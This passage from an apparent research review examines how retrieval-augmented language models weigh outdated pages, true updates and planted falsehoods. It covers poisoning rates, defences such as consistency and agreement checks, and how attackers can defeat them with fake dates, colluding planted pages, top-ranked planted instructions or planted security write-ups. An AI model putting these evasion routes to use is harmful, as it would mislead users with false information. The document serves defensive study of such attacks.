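| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 20 | 29 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91 | 35 | 17 | 41 |

Outdated text misled even the models with better knowledge. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own, but no longer answered 74 of them correctly after reading the outdated text.

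The prompt is close to the opposite of a prior-consistency check, so these rates are near the worst case. With a neutral label and no instruction to follow the document, Qwen 7B still lost 37% of its correct medical answers and Llama 8B lost 30%. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test an instruction that favours the model's own knowledge. In FutureBench, such an instruction roughly halved the rate at which some models repeated false answers to questions whose answers they knew, so it would probably help here too.

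Real passages have a similar effect. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, used BoolQ, a 2019 set of yes-or-no questions with a supporting passage for each. They looked up current answers to the time-sensitive questions and compared how often models matched the current answers and the old ones. GPT-4o mini matched the current answers 4.4 percentage points more often than the old ones without the passages, but matched the old answers 14.9 points more often with them. Adding the passages moved seven of the eight models towards the old answers.

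Some of that shift may not be real. About one in ten of the looked-up answers was wrong, and if a passage steered a model to the right answer on one of those questions, the study would count it as a pull towards the past. The study's estimate that 64% of the BoolQ answers had changed is also hard to reconcile with its other figures. GPT-4o mini matched the current answer on 77.8% of the questions and the old one on 73.3%, which is possible only if at most 49% of the answers had changed.

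### What the remedies did

One of three remedies Ahmed and colleagues tried was to rank newer documents higher in the search. This lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were correct. When the dates were wrong, the ranking never selected the current document, so it blocked every true update.

Another approach was to edit the model's internal activity toward the current answer. This corrected at most two of 14 medical answers and one of 14 legal answers, no better than random edits of the same size.

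The most successful remedy was to state when the old recommendation stopped applying. For 50 reversals, each model saw the same old document twice, once with an evaluation date on which it still applied and once with a later one. A model should follow the document the first time and reject it the second. Of the larger models, Qwen 72B made this switch in six cases and Llama 70B in seven when given only the dates. When the prompt also included the advice's expiry date, Qwen made all 50 switches and Llama made 47 or 50, depending on the format. However, this remedy requires knowing the expiry date, and a system that has that information has already solved most of the problem.

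### When the prior agrees with the old page

Searches often return the old page and the new one together. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and generated questions about facts that had changed between them. They gave three models the current passage with two irrelevant ones, and then added the outdated passage. The prompt gave the current date and each passage's date, and told the models to prefer the most current information. Correct answers still fell from 93.0% to 80.8% for Llama 3.1 70B, from 89.4% to 68.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 77.2% to 53.7% for Qwen2.5 7B.

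The check would probably have made these results worse, even though they look like more support for it. The edits came after Llama 3.1's cutoff of December 2023, so if the Llama models had learned any value for these facts, it was most likely the old one. Their prior would then have matched the outdated passage. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same problem in a test of AI agents' stored memories. The obsolete values often matched familiar knowledge while the invented updates contradicted it, and an obsolete statement could override a correction that the system had also retrieved.

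Outdated documents therefore justify the check only if the model's training cutoff is later than the change. HoH's outdated passages are also earlier versions of the same articles, so they are unusually similar to the current ones. Old pages on the open web vary more and may be easier to recognise as outdated.

### Why the two errors pull against each other

A rule that favours the model protects against old pages and blocks new ones. A rule that favours the document lets in both. Suppose that a share w of the contradicting documents are out of date, that the rest are legitimate updates, and that the check rejects a share r of each. The share of wrong decisions is then

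(1 − r)w + r(1 − w) = w + r(1 − 2w)

If 30% of the contradicting documents are out of date, a system without the check is wrong 30% of the time. A check that rejects every contradicting document is wrong 70% of the time, and one that rejects half of them at random is wrong 50% of the time. If a check is equally likely to reject outdated documents and updates, making it stricter or looser never beats the better of accepting them all and rejecting them all. The check helps only if more than half of the contradicting documents are out of date, or if it rejects outdated documents more often than updates.

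Ahmed and colleagues also tested the current document for all 87 medical questions, so their results give a rough estimate of how often documents must be current for a model to do better by following them. Llama 3.1 70B answered 64 questions correctly without documents and all 87 with the current one. With the outdated document, only six of its 64 correct answers stayed correct. If the outdated document never corrects a mistake, Llama gets more answers right by following documents than by ignoring them when at least 72% of the documents are current. The same calculation gives 53% for Qwen2.5 7B, which got fewer answers right without documents, and about 95% for GPT-5.5, assuming that it faced the same 87 questions and would follow current documents as readily as the others did.

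So a collection fresh enough to improve a weak model can make a strong one worse. These thresholds come from questions about reversals, and they would be much lower for questions whose answers haven't changed. They also depend on a prompt that told the models to follow the document. Walters and colleagues observed that models without such a prompt sometimes keep old answers even when the new evidence is available.

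### One ruling and two cutoffs

In 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. For four decades, *Chevron* had required courts to defer to federal agencies when a law was unclear. Suppose a user asks today whether courts must still defer, and the search returns a 2015 legal guide and a news report on the decision. The table shows how a prior-consistency check would treat each page with an older model and a newer one, assuming each model's prior matches what was true at its cutoff.

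| Page | Llama 3.1 (December 2023 cutoff) | Claude Fable 5.1 (June 2026 cutoff) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 guide: courts must defer | Agrees with the prior, so the check wrongly accepts it | Contradicts the prior, so the check rightly rejects it |
| 2024 report: courts need not defer | Contradicts the prior, so the check wrongly rejects it | Agrees with the prior, so the check rightly accepts it |

Replacing the model reverses all the check's decisions, even though the pages and the check stay the same. Testing the defence on one model is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat the same documents with the next. If the court restored the old rule next year, Claude Fable 5.1 would in turn be out of date, as Llama 3.1 is now.

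### Models that hold both values

A model can give outdated answers even about changes that happened before its training cutoff. If the cutoff is June 2026, the training data includes about two years of text on *Loper Bright* and forty years of text that treats *Chevron* as law. The model may have learned both answers and still give the old one.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* examined this with handovers of office between 2010 and 2024. To separate missing knowledge from a tendency to give the old name, it counted a conflict only if the model gave the new name a high enough probability when the question included a date. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. The researchers also copied the model's internal state at a single layer from a run with the date into a run without it. This changed the answer to the new name in 72% to 85% of cases, which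 is good evidence that the model already had the newer fact.

For these facts, a check built on the model's default answer rejects the current page and accepts the outdated one. Asking the model for the current, most up-to-date answer produced the new name in only 15% to 42% of conflicts, much less often than putting a date in the question did.

An operator can't easily find these facts in advance either. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity did little better than chance at identifying them, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.66. The affected facts also differed between models. Of 1,287 handovers that caused a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four, so a list made for one model would be of little use for another.

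### Measuring both errors on the same questions

No study seems to have tested a rule that favours the model over the document by giving it both outdated documents and legitimate updates for the same questions. *ClashEval* measured how often its probability check accepted a wrong document and how often it rejected a correct one, but the wrong documents contained altered answers, not old ones.

The closest result comes from a side experiment by Ahmed and colleagues. They showed two small models the current and the outdated recommendation for each of the 87 medical questions, one at a time and with dates, and asked them to label each one as current, superseded or uncertain. A system could use these labels to discard every document that the model didn't label as current.

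| Model | Outdated documents discarded | Current documents discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77 of 87 | 1 of 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87 of 87 | 39 of 87 |

If 30% of the documents were out of date, this filter would make the wrong decision about 4% of the time with Qwen and 31% of the time with Llama. Accepting every document would be wrong 30% of the time, so the filter would do slightly worse than that with Llama, despite Llama's perfect record on old documents. Qwen's accuracy may come more from the dates in the prompt than from its medical knowledge, since it had answered only 51 of the questions correctly without documents. Nobody ran the filter, and the labels didn't stop the models from using the documents. Qwen had marked 49 old documents as uncertain on questions it could answer correctly without them, but when told to follow the documents, it no longer answered 36 of those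 questions correctly.

Whether the model or the document is right depends on which has the newer value. A reliable publication date would help, because a page written after the model's training cutoff can't be older than the model's knowledge. Comparing the wording of documents doesn't help. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that a sentence with a replaced value was on average more similar to the original than a paraphrase was, because changing "8000" to "8080" is a smaller edit than rewriting the sentence.

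Better organised evidence can reduce both errors. Özer and Yıldız scored questions separately according to whether the model had answered them correctly without documents. With ordinary retrieval, Llama 3 8B kept 86% of its correct answers and corrected 73% of its wrong ones. When the system first sorted the facts in the documents by subject, relation and date, these figures rose to 92% and 83%. The questions named a year, which identified the value to look for, whereas a user asking who runs PayPal doesn't give a date.

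*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* tested models with both false and outdated pages on the same 144 questions. In one method, a reasoning model filtered out documents that seemed irrelevant or unreliable. When the documents included false pages with visible web addresses, the filter raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. When the misleading pages were outdated instead, accuracy fell only from 64.6% to 62.5%. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the same filter cut accuracy on the set with false pages from 34.8% to 19.8%. The filter may have drawn on the models' priors, but the study didn't measure how much.

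## What evidence should let a contradicting fact through, and how can it be faked?

A prior-consistency check does less harm if other evidence can override it. The best-tested kind of evidence is a trusted source that gives the same new value. In one experiment, accepting this evidence recovered nearly all the updates that a check had blocked, but it did more harm than good once attackers could plant enough sources. Recent dates and agreement among pages are easier to find, but attackers can fake both.

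### A trusted source

Metales and Grabenheinrich added an exception to their gap check, the filter that holds back claims to which the original model assigns a very low probability. If a trusted source gives the same value as the claim, the model learns the claim regardless of the judge's verdict. They tested this on the smaller Qwen model with the simulated judge described earlier. Sources were available for either all or half of the true claims.

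| System | Updates learned, all sourced | Updates learned, half sourced | Lies per 1,000 learned claims, all sourced | Lies per 1,000 learned claims, half sourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90% | 90% | 42 | 44 |
| Judge and gap check | 24% | 24% | 33 | 32 |
| Judge, gap check and trusted sources | 98% | 62% | 18 | 24 |

When every claim had a source, the model learned even more updates than with the judge alone, because the source also overruled the judge's mistakes. When only half the claims had sources, which is more realistic, the check roughly halved the lies, but the share of updates the model learned was 28 points lower than with the judge alone.

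The exception helped more when the judge was a real model, because such judges rejected most updates even when they saw the source. Letting updates bypass the judge worked better than showing it the source. With phi4 as judge, adding the check and the exception raised the share of updates the model learned from 19% to 47% and cut lies from 23 to 9 per 1,000 learned claims.

No lie got through the exception in these runs, but only because Metales and Grabenheinrich had assumed that no lie would have a matching source. They then dropped that assumption in runs where half the claims had sources. When 10% of the lies about known facts had a planted source, lies among the learned claims rose from 23 to 35 per 1,000. At 30%, the rate rose to 65, compared with 41 for the judge alone. If the rate rises steadily between those two points, the whole system becomes worse than the judge alone once about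 one in seven lies about known facts has a planted source.

Even without an attacker, sources can be out of date. When 30% of the sourced updates came with a source that still gave the old value, the share of updates learned fell from 63% to 48%. This can easily happen. PayPal's own website, which would be on most lists of trusted sources, carried the outdated article that GPT-5.6 Luna cited for Alex Chriss.

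In a RAG system, the retrieved page is the claim being checked, so the trusted source has to be something else, such as a company filing to confirm who the chief executive is or the exchange's own data to confirm a share price. Someone has to choose these sources for each kind of fact, and many questions will have none. The experiment also supplied the right sentence for each sourced fact, whereas a real system would have to find it. A real system would therefore probably fall short of the 98%.

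### Agreement among pages

Where no trusted source exists, a system can check whether the retrieved pages agree with one another. RobustRAG has the model answer separately from each passage or small group of passages, so that one planted passage can spoil only one answer. One version counts how many answers contain each keyword, drops the rare ones and has the model write a final answer from the rest. Another combines the next-word probabilities that the model produces from each passage or group.

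Counting keywords loses a lot of information, as Shen and colleagues point out. On a task of writing short biographies, with no attack, undefended models scored between 72.6 and 81 out of 100, and RobustRAG scored between 56 and 61.2. Their own method, ReliabilityRAG, keeps or drops whole pages instead:

1. The model answers the question from each page separately. The system drops any page from which the model answers "I don't know".
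2. A smaller model, trained to detect contradictions, compares every pair of answers. It marks a pair as contradictory if it puts the probability of a contradiction above 50%.
3. The system finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked pages.
4. The model answers the question again, using only the pages in that set.

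On biographies, this scored between 73 and 80.1, about the same as no defence.

Suppose a search for PayPal's chief executive returns ten pages. The top three name Enrique Lores, and the other seven are older and name Chriss. Every Lores page contradicts every Chriss page, so the largest set without a contradiction is the seven old pages. The new pages rank first, but rank only breaks ties. The final prompt therefore contains nothing about Lores, and the model answers "Chriss" without having seen both names and their dates together. If five pages had named each man, the tie would have gone to the set with the top-ranked page, and the model would have answered "Lores."

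RobustRAG might do slightly better here. "Lores" appears in three of the ten answers, so RobustRAG keeps the name if the threshold is low enough. But the model would then have to choose between two names, probably without the dates that explain why they differ.

This failure comes from the assumption that honest pages agree, not directly from the model's prior. Shen and colleagues prove that, if attackers control at most a fifth of the pages and the contradiction detector makes few enough errors, the chance of a planted page in the chosen set shrinks towards zero as the number of pages grows. With ten pages, two of them planted, the proof applies only if the detector marks at most about 6% of the pairs of honest pages as contradictory. In the PayPal example, all ten pages are honest and 21 of the 45 pairs, or 47%, contradict each other. The detector is right to mark these pairs as contradictory,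 but they count as errors in the proof.

Yet ReliabilityRAG barely reduced accuracy on the RealTimeQA questions, and a version for 50 passages raised it by 5 to 9 points, depending on the model. This is probably because most of these questions are about new events, so older pages have no earlier answer to repeat. Pages that don't answer the question drop out, so two or three correct pages can be a majority. The score is good evidence that the method handles such news, but it hardly tests the case where seven pages with an old answer outnumber three with the new one.

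The 50-passage version also gives rank more influence. It draws 20 pairs of passages, with each rank 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above, and then looks for the largest set of answers among the 20 that don't contradict each other. If three Lores pages top a list of 50 and the rest are old, about 47% of the pairs would contain at least one of them, although they make up only 6% of the list. So the new name has a reasonable chance if the search engine ranks the new pages first.

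An attacker who reaches the top of the results gets the same advantage. When Shen and colleagues put a planted instruction in first place, accuracy on the news questions fell from 72% to 54% with Mistral 7B and from 77% to 69% with GPT-4o mini. In last place, it had no effect on either model. They argue that search engines have spent two decades making the top places hard to capture. That is a fair point for popular searches, but it is probably weaker for a name or event that people have only just started searching for.

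Other defences penalise a lone page more directly. In Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, one model turns the retrieved documents into short factual claims, and an audit scores each claim:

risk = influence × (1 − support)

A claim's support is the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. Its influence is how much the answer changes when the system removes it. The audit rejects any claim with a risk above 0.65. The first page to report that Lores had taken over would have no support and, if it changed the answer, high influence, which is the pattern the audit is meant to catch.

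The defence cut the success rate of attacks using a single planted document from 27.5% to 2.1%, averaged over five sets of questions. But when attackers planted several documents that confirmed one another, 70.3% got past the audit. The audit may therefore reject a true report that appears in only one document, yet accept false reports that support each other.

Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest counting independent chains of transmission instead of pages, since a copy adds no evidence. They take the idea from hadith scholarship, which gives special standing to reports carried by so many separate chains that collusion is implausible. For news, this would mean treating forty reprints of one agency story as one report. They haven't tested it, and it is hard to tell which pages copied which, especially when a language model has reworded them.

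### Dates

Three new pages should outweigh seven old ones if the system can tell which are new, but adding dates to passages has had little effect. When Phan and Nguyen stated the date of each passage in their Vietnamese test, the small models' share of outdated answers fell by at most 4 points.

Including today's date helps more, at least when it is in the question itself. Offering models a tool that returns the date is a poor substitute. Of six models with reasoning off, five never called the tool, and the sixth called it for 29% of the questions but gave the old province every time.

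A date can also lead a model to report changes that didn't happen. When the question included a date after the reform, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 assigned some places to a neighbouring province by mistake, and their accuracy on places whose province had not changed fell by about 20 points. An operator who adds a date should therefore test its effect on unchanged facts as well as changed ones.

Anyone who can publish a page can choose the date on it. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), researchers added invented publication dates to the text of search results and had seven models rank them. All seven favoured the passages with newer dates, though nothing else in the passages had changed. The average date of the top half of the results moved forward by four to fifteen months, depending on the model and the test set. An attacker would probably get a similar boost from putting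 today's date on a planted page.

Even a genuine collection date can mislead, because it records when a crawler fetched a page, not when anyone last edited it. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave five open models an older and a newer revision of the same Wikipedia page, each with its true revision time. In one example, the older revision lists the hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one lists him with the Boston Bruins. The questions were about a date when the newer revision applied.

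The researchers then labelled one revision as collected on that date and the other as collected a day later. When the older revision got the matching date, accuracy was 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points lower than when the newer one did. For Qwen2.5 72B, it fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. The prompt always included the true revision times, which were enough to answer correctly. On a smaller set of pages, accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points when the models were told to ignore the collection dates.

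This could happen without any attack, for example if a system fetches an outdated copy of a page today after storing the newer original yesterday. The problem seems to be shrinking. The effect was small in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and letting Qwen3.5 reason before answering cut its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. The effect was also much smaller for all the models when both collection dates were far from the date in the question.

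Dates can still help the system discount outdated pages. If a search engine's own records show that a page hasn't changed since 2024, that page can't describe a change that happened in 2026. A recent date does little to separate true reports of a change from false ones, because both are new.

The same goes for expiry dates, which made the larger models that Ahmed and colleagues tested much better at handling old advice. A page saying that Chriss left PayPal on 1 March 2026 supplies such a date, but a forged page could too. A model that reasons carefully about dates might be more likely to accept the forgery than a model that ignores them.

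### Facts supplied by the developer

An operator can avoid the forgery problem by putting the fact in the model's standing instructions, where someone who only publishes web pages can't alter it. They could state, for example, that Enrique Lores became chief executive of PayPal on 1 March 2026. In TrustRAG, the model's own note might then name Lores. If so, the check would accept the true page and mark down the old ones, and the operator would keep the check's protection without getting an outdated answer.

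Phan and Nguyen made the closest measurement. They named Vietnam's reform in the question to test whether models would then use what they knew about it. For some models, this worked much better than giving a date. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the new province for 20% of the old addresses when the question included a date and for 78% when it named the reform. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 14% to 60%.

But mentioning the reform also led models to apply it where it didn't belong. On one group of questions about places the reform hadn't changed, Haiku's accuracy fell from 99% to 33%. MiniMax-M3, which didn't appear to have any knowledge of the reform, correctly named 43% of the new provinces, up from none, probably by guessing which neighbour a province had merged with. In both cases the prompt mentioned the reform but left the model to infer its consequences. Supplying the exact new value should be safer,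 though the model may still reject it, as the judges in Metales and Grabenheinrich's study often did with trusted sources.

Coverage is the bigger limitation. Korn Ferry counted 411 changes of chief executive in 2025, more than one a day, and someone would have to confirm each one and add it to the list. The list can also go out of date, and then the operator's own instructions support the stale answer. This approach works for a few facts that many users ask about, such as heads of government, or for a company's assistant that answers questions about that company, but it can't cover the news in general.

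### Giving both values, or no answer

A system that can't tell which value is current could report both. Some recent models already do this unprompted. When asked about an old Vietnamese address, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the old province and then mentioned the change in 70% of cases. It gave the new province alone in 2%, so it looks almost completely out of date under a strict score, even though 86% of its answers included the new province. Models from other companies hardly ever gave both.

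Reporting both answers is much better for a human reader than giving a stale answer with no warning, but it is less useful to a program that reads only the first name listed. With the date in the system prompt and reasoning on, Claude Opus 5.5 named both provinces in 96% of its answers and almost always put the old one first. Reporting both also means repeating planted claims. A user who asks who runs PayPal and gets two names, one invented by an attacker, is worse off than one who gets only the right name.

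The other option is to decline to answer, as the defence by Yu and colleagues does when too few claims pass the audit or the remaining claims conflict. With no planted documents, it declined 40% of questions on average, ranging from 21% for MS MARCO to 60% for HotpotQA. When it did answer, it was right 78% to 86% of the time, compared with 46% to 67% for the undefended system, which answered every question. Because it declined so often, the defended system answered fewer questions correctly overall, about 49% compared with 53% without the defence.

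A loss of 4 points seems small given how many wrong answers were replaced with refusals, but these were standard benchmark questions, not news. A defence that relies on support from other pages would probably refuse more often when few pages exist, and people who use a search assistant for news would notice. Refusals also give attackers an easier goal. Instead of making the system give a false answer about who runs PayPal, they may only need to plant a page that contradicts the true one to stop it from answering.

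### The first hours after a change

All these kinds of evidence are weakest just after an event. The trusted source may not have updated its page, and nobody has added the fact to the operator's list. Few pages report the change, so a vote among pages returns the old value. A false report published then looks the same as a true one, since both are new, contradict the model and have little support.

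In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied security agents, which are AI systems that read public write-ups of software flaws and use them to analyse or test other systems. These write-ups often appear before the software's maker has published any guidance. They planted write-ups containing a false claim, for example that some built-in protection made a flaw harmless, and recorded whether the agent's plan relied on it.

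Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claim every time for three famous security flaws, including Log4Shell from 2021, but adopted it for seven of eight flaws disclosed after its training cutoff. The eighth was in Redis, a database program, and the model's knowledge of the software was enough for it to reject the claim, though an earlier model had accepted it. The FutureBench results for news events follow the same pattern.

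Park and colleagues attribute the results to whether the agent can check a claim against the files in front of it, against what it learned in training, or against neither. This explanation is plausible, but they assigned the real flaws to these levels partly according to which claims the agent had adopted, so the fit supports it less than it seems to. The sample is also small. The study measures only how often agents accept lies, so it doesn't show how often a check would reject true reports about the same new flaws.

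On five practice challenges, telling the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it couldn't reduced its adoption of the false claims from 100% to about zero, because it could inspect the program's source code instead. Early news is difficult because a model that reads a report about a new chief executive has nothing comparable to inspect. Comparing several sources also reduced adoption, but only when a correct source was available. Without one, a wider search returned more weak evidence.

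Audits of popular chatbots are more encouraging, though they mostly concern falsehoods that others have had time to debunk. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines with false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the test used 30 questions on six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled it in June, and every chatbot caught the falsehood.

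The shelling happened about two months before NPR published the results, so the chatbots could probably find plenty of reporting on who was responsible. The question also blamed the wrong country for a real event, whereas a false report of a change invents the event. A chatbot that doubts everything would pass a test made up only of falsehoods. Hours after the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT denied that it had happened. The same answer would have counted as a success if the news had been false.

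About sixty S&P 500 companies change chief executive each year, or slightly more than one a week. If attackers planted one false report of such a change every week, nearly half of the reported changes would be false. In the first hour, a true report and a false one might each have only a single page as evidence. A day later, a company statement and coverage from several newsrooms would normally support the true report, and the company would probably have denied the false one.

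Waiting therefore separates the two better than anything the system can read in the first hour, but its answer is stale in the meantime. Park and colleagues recommend that an agent treat a plan as provisional when it depends on a single claim that the agent can't verify. Similarly, a system asked about PayPal on the morning of the change would name Chriss, mention the one page that names Lores and when it appeared, and add that the company has not yet confirmed it.
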